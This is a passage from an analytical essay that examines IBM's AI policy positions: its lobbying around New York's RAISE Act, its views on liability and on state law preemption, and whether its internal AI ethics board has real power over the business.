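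The point about control is a good one, since it would be unfair to punish a developer for every crime that someone commits with a freely available tool. But developers' lack of control after release is also a reason to give them duties before it, while they can still act. The original bill's main restriction applied at that stage. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* described it as primarily a transparency bill, which also stopped a company from releasing a model if the company's own tests found an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". That is much narrower than liability for whatever users do.

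On 23 November 2025 the coalition began running advertisements titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". In *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, an article for The Verge, Field (2025) estimated from Meta's advertising records that the advertisements had cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and might have reached more than two million people. Field asked several member universities whether they knew about the campaign, and none commented.

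Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill's text with language almost identical to SB 53, the narrower transparency law California had passed that year, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The version she signed in December dropped the legislature's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Large developers will still have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents when the law takes effect in January 2027.

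There is no good reason to credit the coalition's advertisements with this. Transformer found that another industry group, the American Innovators Network, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta had also concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like this one. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* cited sources who said Hochul's changes went beyond what the city's main technology lobby had asked for.

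IBM's responsibility is also uncertain. The AI Alliance Association, not IBM, signed the letter, and Field names IBM only as a member. Membership alone proves little, since it would make the universities equally responsible. IBM's position is somewhat different because it co-founded the coalition and still presents it to governments as a partner on AI safety. After the fight over SB 1047, IBM also had reason to expect the coalition to campaign against laws of this kind. It is reasonable to ask whether IBM agreed with the letter, but not to treat the letter as IBM's.

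### State laws and the White House

Krishna's own statements are better evidence because he clearly speaks for IBM. In Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy*, in October 2025, he said that IBM had been advocating federal legislation and that he was "actually sorry" Senator Ted Cruz's attempt to impose a moratorium on state AI laws had failed. Asked what rules the federal government should impose, he named no new ones. He said existing laws on mail fraud and consumer protection could already apply to people who deliberately misuse AI.

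A moratorium on state laws goes beyond what Montgomery asked for in 2023. She wanted a federal law to override state laws on the same subjects, replacing many sets of duties with one. A moratorium removes the state duties even if Congress never replaces them. She also asked Congress for impact assessments and compulsory disclosure, which laws against mail fraud do not require.

IBM still states its older position in writing. Its *Government and Regulatory Affairs* calls for regular audits of algorithms and public reporting on their effects. Krishna told Fox Business in 2026 that it is "good to have the guardrails around innovation" and that banking regulators were always going to regulate the use of AI (*IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*).

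In June 2026, Krishna also supported a White House executive order on AI and cybersecurity, which Axios described as a narrowed version in *IBM CEO backs Trump's narrowed AI executive order* (2026). Krishna's *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order* (2026) praised the effort to secure AI and open-source software but did not mention who should pay when AI causes harm. His support therefore neither contradicts the company's position on accountability nor adds much to it.

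Lobbying records give only limited evidence of what IBM sought on AI. Quiver Quantitative reported a federal filing in which IBM disclosed $1.22 million of lobbying for the second quarter of 2025, on subjects that included AI, quantum computing and the federal budget. Such filings list subjects and bills but don't have to include what the company asked for, and the total doesn't separate spending on AI from spending on other subjects.

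### How well IBM's replies hold up

IBM has asked for regulation for years, but the rules it proposes would limit companies' obligations and liability, including through safe harbours, no private lawsuits and a preference for voluntary standards on bias. When Krishna had the chance in 2025 to say which federal rules should replace the states' laws, he talked about existing laws.

IBM also argues that open development spreads the benefits of AI and makes it safer. Cox told senators that regulators, academics and businesses can inspect and improve open models, and called such models one of the strongest ways to manage risks such as poor transparency and security. This is a real advantage for a bank that must know what data shaped its software. Open development does less to reduce the risks the RAISE Act addresses, because being able to inspect a model doesn't stop someone from misusing a copy,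 and the developer can't recall the copies. Openness is a good reason to write the duties carefully, but it doesn't justify exempting the most capable open models from them.

Even some of IBM's opponents support the argument against fifty different state regimes. Montgomery said in The Asia Business Daily's *IBM Vice President* that it is difficult to ensure safety if companies and governments approach it "in a fragmented way". Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly, agreed that a federal law would be best, but told Transformer that "the optimal version is one that exists". New York's final text largely follows California's, so the states reduced the patchwork there without a moratorium. Congress may in time produce the single standard that IBM wants, but CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reported that President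 Trump was still dismissing calls for new guardrails in September 2026. States under both parties have kept legislating. Fortune's *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (2026) listed Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon among those that passed AI laws that year. A moratorium would have left people in such states with only the existing laws.

### Liability

IBM's 2018 principles do not promise support for any particular AI law, so lobbying against one can't break them. The closest thing to a commitment is Krishna's request, in Inquirer Business' *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI* (2023), that lawmakers make AI's creators and deployers "accountable, not immune to liability". He argued that an employer could not escape a discrimination claim by blaming its software, and that a developer whose financial algorithm promoted fraud should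 be liable for the harm. The Daily Tribune (2025) reported that IBM was still making the same argument in April 2025.

The AI Alliance's letter two months later can be reconciled with Krishna's position, though it appears to contradict it. Krishna had said in Politico's *IBM CEO* that developers should answer for flaws in their systems and deployers for misusing them. The coalition objected to making developers answer for other people's misuse. However, the ban on releasing a model that fails its own developer's tests has much more to do with flaws than with misuse.

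IBM's statements on liability are harder to reconcile. In December 2023, Krishna said in Storyboard18's *Having safeguards is better than having no guardrails* that legislation should make companies legally liable for what their models do, "which means if your models do bad things, you can get sued". Six months earlier, Montgomery had told the Senate that AI needed no new liability framework and that individuals should not be able to sue under a new AI law. The existing right to sue under common law could narrow the gap. But Krishna was asking for new legislation, and a reader of his interview would not guess that IBM had advised Congress against both a new framework and new private lawsuits.

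The charge of contradiction is fair on liability, where IBM's public message went further than its advice to Congress. The moratorium is a lesser inconsistency, since IBM had always wanted federal law to override state laws but had not previously asked to block them without a federal law to replace them. Otherwise, IBM mostly looks like a company that prefers rules that cost it less and says so fairly openly. That preference is a reason to discount its advice, but it is ethics-washing only if IBM presents it as more than self-interest.

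## Does IBM's ethics board have power over the business?

IBM's ethics board is supposed to restrain the company where the law doesn't, and that matters only if the board can stop a sale that a business unit wants to make. IBM says the board can, and a former co-chair has described one case in which it did. But nearly all the evidence comes from IBM, and the company's five-year review of the board doesn't give the number of projects the board has examined or refused.

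### Who decides, and how a project reaches them

Francesca Rossi and Betsy Greytok now chair the board, according to IBM. Christina Montgomery was still co-chair in November 2024. Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021) said the board had about 20 members, all department leaders. IBM doesn't name the other members on its current board page, but it quoted several of them for the board's fifth anniversary. IBM's five-year review quotes the executives in charge of sustainability and social responsibility, a research scientist, and Ritika Gunnar, who managed the company's data and AI software products. IBM's *Balancing innovation and trust* quotes Jesus Mantas, a global managing partner, and Jon Lester, a human-resources executive who was about to join.

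A Policy Advisory Committee of IBM's most senior leaders oversees the ethics board. IBM said in 2023 that the committee helps set the company's strategy and tolerance for risk. Elsewhere, IBM says the committee is responsible for the company's objectives on regulation and public policy, so the executives who oversee the ethics board also decide what IBM wants from lawmakers.

Rossi described the review process in Carnegie Council's *Can You Code Gut Feeling?* (2022). A team that wants to sell something to a client first talks to a "focal point", an employee who represents the board in the team's business unit. The focal point considers what data the product uses, who will use it and where, and whether someone could also use it for a harmful purpose. If the risk seems serious enough, the board discusses the project. It can approve the sale, approve it with conditions such as contractual limits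 on use, or refuse it. Rossi gave three grounds for refusal: the technology is not good, the intended use is not good, or the client is "not aligned to our values".

Much of the board's power depends on the focal points, who work in the units whose projects they screen. The board may never hear of a project that a focal point considers harmless.

Rossi also said that the board was at first mostly a place for discussion and had little ability to make decisions, so IBM restructured it. The company had allowed for such a change, since its early commitment to an advisory body also contained the words "eventually govern", as Marianna Ganapini noted in her Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of the World Economic Forum's study of IBM.

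### One refusal

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to customise facial recognition to spot fevers and face coverings. Montgomery told Reuters that the board declined. It had concluded that manual checks would be enough and intrude less on privacy, because nobody would keep the photos for an AI database.

If this is accurate, the board turned down work that a client had requested, which a purely advisory body could not have done. But the account rests on Montgomery's word, and Reuters gave neither the client's name nor the value of the work. IBM was also about to leave general-purpose facial recognition, a decision it says it made over months, so the board may have refused business that the company no longer wanted. The date is also uncertain. Reuters placed the refusal six months before the exit, but IBM announced the exit in June 2020, which would put the refusal before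 the pandemic.

Google gave Reuters a fuller account of one of its own refusals. Its cloud unit had considered helping a financial firm decide whom to lend to, and thought the market could become worth billions of dollars a year. In October 2020 an internal committee of about 20 people voted unanimously against the project because the system might repeat past discrimination. The committee then told the unit to avoid all deals on creditworthiness until it could resolve such concerns. Google's account is also self-reported, but it includes a date, a vote, a commercial cost and a rule for later cases. Reuters could report little about the IBM refusal beyond the request and the board's reasons.

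Rossi has said that the board refuses other offerings too, but gave no examples. In a 2025 interview with IEEE Spectrum, excerpted in *How to Avoid Ethical Red Flags in Your AI Projects* (Currier, 2025), she said that the review "may lead to modifications". Lester said he presented to the board several times before joining it and found its advice on human-resources tools very useful. That suggests the board looks at IBM's internal AI as well as its products, but Lester did not say what his team changed as a result.

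### A test of power

To separate a working ethics office from a symbolic one, Biddle and colleagues use a theory of power inside organisations that Hickson and four co-authors published in 1971. Power here means being able to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. A department has it when other departments depend on its decisions or resources. Three conditions must hold, each at least to some degree:

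1. The department copes with uncertainty for the organisation. An AI ethics office does this if it influences decisions about products whose effects on users and whose reception by regulators are hard to predict.
2. The organisation cannot easily replace it. The members of an ethics office would need to understand both ethics and AI and be able to work with engineers, and the company would have to lack that combination elsewhere.
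3. The department is central. Its work connects with that of other departments, and the organisation's main work would quickly suffer if it stopped.

Biddle and colleagues use Google's outside council as their example of failure. Google announced the council on 26 March 2019 to advise on difficult questions such as facial recognition, and dissolved it nine days later after protests over its membership. Its unpaid members would have met four times a year and made recommendations that Google's developers could ignore. Biddle and colleagues argue that closing the council would have disrupted little even if it had lasted longer. They are judging its design, since it never had time to do any work.

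An office can pass this test and still be part of ethics-washing, because a company may use a powerful office badly or too little. Biddle and colleagues describe three such offices. An under-resourced office has authority but lacks the capacity to monitor a large company. A selectively committed office enforces its principles until they become inconvenient, for example by letting a product skip review to meet a deadline. A co-opted office uses its power to help with wrongdoing. It might insist that researchers get consent from their subjects while covering up misconduct that would cost the company more.

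### The test applied to IBM

Biddle and colleagues do not assess IBM, so the verdicts below are not theirs. "Not stated" means IBM gives no answer in its five-year review or on its current page about the board.

| Question | What is known | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Do senior people sit on the board? | Several executives have spoken publicly as members | Shown by evidence |
| Do risky projects need its approval? | Rossi describes a review that can end in approval, conditions or refusal | Asserted by IBM |
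| Has it refused any? | Montgomery described one refusal to Reuters, and Rossi says there are others | Asserted by IBM |
| Does it have enough money and staff? | It had about 20 members in 2021, with help from focal points and a project office | Not stated |
| Does anyone outside IBM monitor it? | Rossi said in 2022 that IBM had chosen not to have an external advisory board | Asserted by IBM on advisers; not stated on audits |
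| Who can remove members? | IBM employs the members but gives no rules for removing them | Not stated |

If IBM's account is true, the board has some power, because it decides what to do about products with uncertain effects and its focal points connect it with every business unit. It is less clear how hard the board would be to replace. IBM's privacy office already handles much of the company's compliance with AI law and could probably carry on without the board. But IBM would lose a place where senior managers can turn down a project that is legal and profitable, so the refusals matter more than anything else in the table.

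Passing the test would not prove much, however, because an office needs only a little of each quality to pass. One refusal in several years would show that the board isn't purely symbolic, but it would be far from enough to show that the board restrains a company of IBM's size.

IBM's size makes it reasonable to worry that the board lacks resources. Green and Lim (2021), in *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI*, admired the program but thought a central board was not enough to oversee more than 345,000 employees in over 175 countries. To address this, IBM spreads the work among focal points, volunteers and trained staff. Whether that is enough depends on how many focal points there are and how much time they get, and IBM gives neither figure in its five-year review.

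The Home Office contract would be a good test of selective commitment. Rossi said that the process covers risky offerings for any client anywhere, and a face-matching platform for the police is plainly one. If the board approved the contract, its reasons and any conditions would show how it weighs a large contract against IBM's 2020 promises. If nobody referred the contract to the board, the process missed an obvious case. IBM doesn't mention the contract in its five-year review. As for co-option, there is no evidence that the board has helped to hide misconduct.

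Biddle and colleagues also argue that a company that advertises its ethics owes critics a good-faith answer, and that failing to give one is a reason, though not proof, to suspect ethics-washing. By this standard, IBM's 2020 reply to EDRi counts against the company if EDRi is right that the reply answered none of the network's fifteen questions. But those questions were about facial recognition. The gaps in the table are weaker evidence, because leaving something out of an anniversary report is different from refusing to answer when asked.

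### The World Economic Forum's case study

IBM's defenders can cite a case study of the company that the World Economic Forum published in September 2021 with the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University. It followed one on Microsoft in a series that, according to Green of the Center and Lim of the Forum, features organisations that "have made meaningful contributions and progress in technology ethics". The organisers of a series with that aim select companies they expect to praise, so a favourable result is little evidence of how IBM compares with others.

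In their summary, Green and Lim do not explain how the researchers gathered their evidence, whom they interviewed or what access IBM gave them. They do mention that IBM was working on several of the Forum's AI initiatives, including its Global AI Council. Tech Ethics Lab's *Recommended Reading WEF and Markkula Center for Applied Ethics IBM Case Study* called the study "independent", but the lab is a joint project of IBM and the University of Notre Dame. IBM later wrote in a corporate report that the Forum and the Markkula Center had "recognized IBM as an AI ethics leader" by publishing the study.

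These ties don't make the study wrong. Anyone can download the free toolkits it describes, including one with 70 measures of fairness and 10 methods for reducing bias. But Green and Lim describe what IBM set up and say little about what the board changed. They wrote that "over time, there might be ways to measure" the successes and failures of such programs, conceding that this had yet to be done. Ganapini did treat IBM's decision on facial recognition as a sign of real commitment. She disclosed that she was working with Rossi's research team at the time, and she still called for independent oversight and audits of companies.

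### Employees as judges

Rossi defends the decision to keep the board internal, arguing that its members run their divisions and can carry out its decisions there. She also argues that IBM learns more by working with many outside organisations than it would from a small, fixed group of advisers.

Research on board design supports part of this defence. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) compared the options for companies that build the most advanced AI. They worked from existing boards and earlier literature, without interviewing anyone or measuring results, and did not examine IBM. They concluded that internal boards get information more easily and understand the company better, while outsiders depend on what is public or what the company chooses to share. This helps when a project is confidential and a client is waiting for an answer. They also thought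 management tends to take senior members more seriously, which matters for a board that has no legal means of enforcing its decisions.

IBM's board also has the weaknesses of an internal board. Schuett and colleagues point out that management can disband such a board whenever it likes, and that members have less protection if they recommend something unwelcome. Members also find it harder to speak openly about risks when the remedy would cost money. At IBM, the conflict of interest is visible in the members' job titles. Gunnar helped to run the AI software business, which includes the governance product that IBM sells on the strength of its ethics work. Such members have a selfish reason to be careful, since a scandal would hurt their divisions. But that reason is weakest when a contract is lucrative, legal and unlikely to attract attention, which is when an ethics board is most needed.

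Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that company ethics committees could be better than any other solution if they were truly independent and transparent. Galaski did not think that was realistic, however, and favoured external oversight.

Research gives some support to both sides. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. It found that firms had increasingly set up oversight boards and formal procedures, and that staff were getting clearer instructions to take fairness and transparency seriously. But nearly all the studies mentioned that companies supported this work too little compared with building and releasing AI. In regulated fields such as finance and health care, companies often formally required fairness testing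 to signal their commitment, but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it.

Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which has a stake in the subject, though that hardly explains the criticism. The larger limitation is the kind of evidence available. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so researchers know much more about what employees say than about what boards change. Deng and colleagues mention IBM for its toolkits, which practitioners have taken up more widely since 2023.

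An external board does not guarantee power either. Google's outside council never began work, while, according to the company, one of its internal committees gave up a promising business. Outsiders can, however, protest at less risk to their careers. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, a police equipment maker, resigned when the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones without consulting them first. An IBM executive who objected as publicly would be criticising their own employer. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one AI ethics board that could make binding decisions, Meta's Oversight Board. Meta funds it several years in advance through a trust, which makes it harder for the company to use money as leverage.

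IBM could keep its ethics board internal and still let outsiders judge the board's work. Axon's board published two annual reports, and IBM could release yearly totals of the projects its board approved, restricted and refused without naming a client. Confidentiality is a poor excuse for withholding these totals, since IBM (2023) says the board already makes its review results available to every employee.
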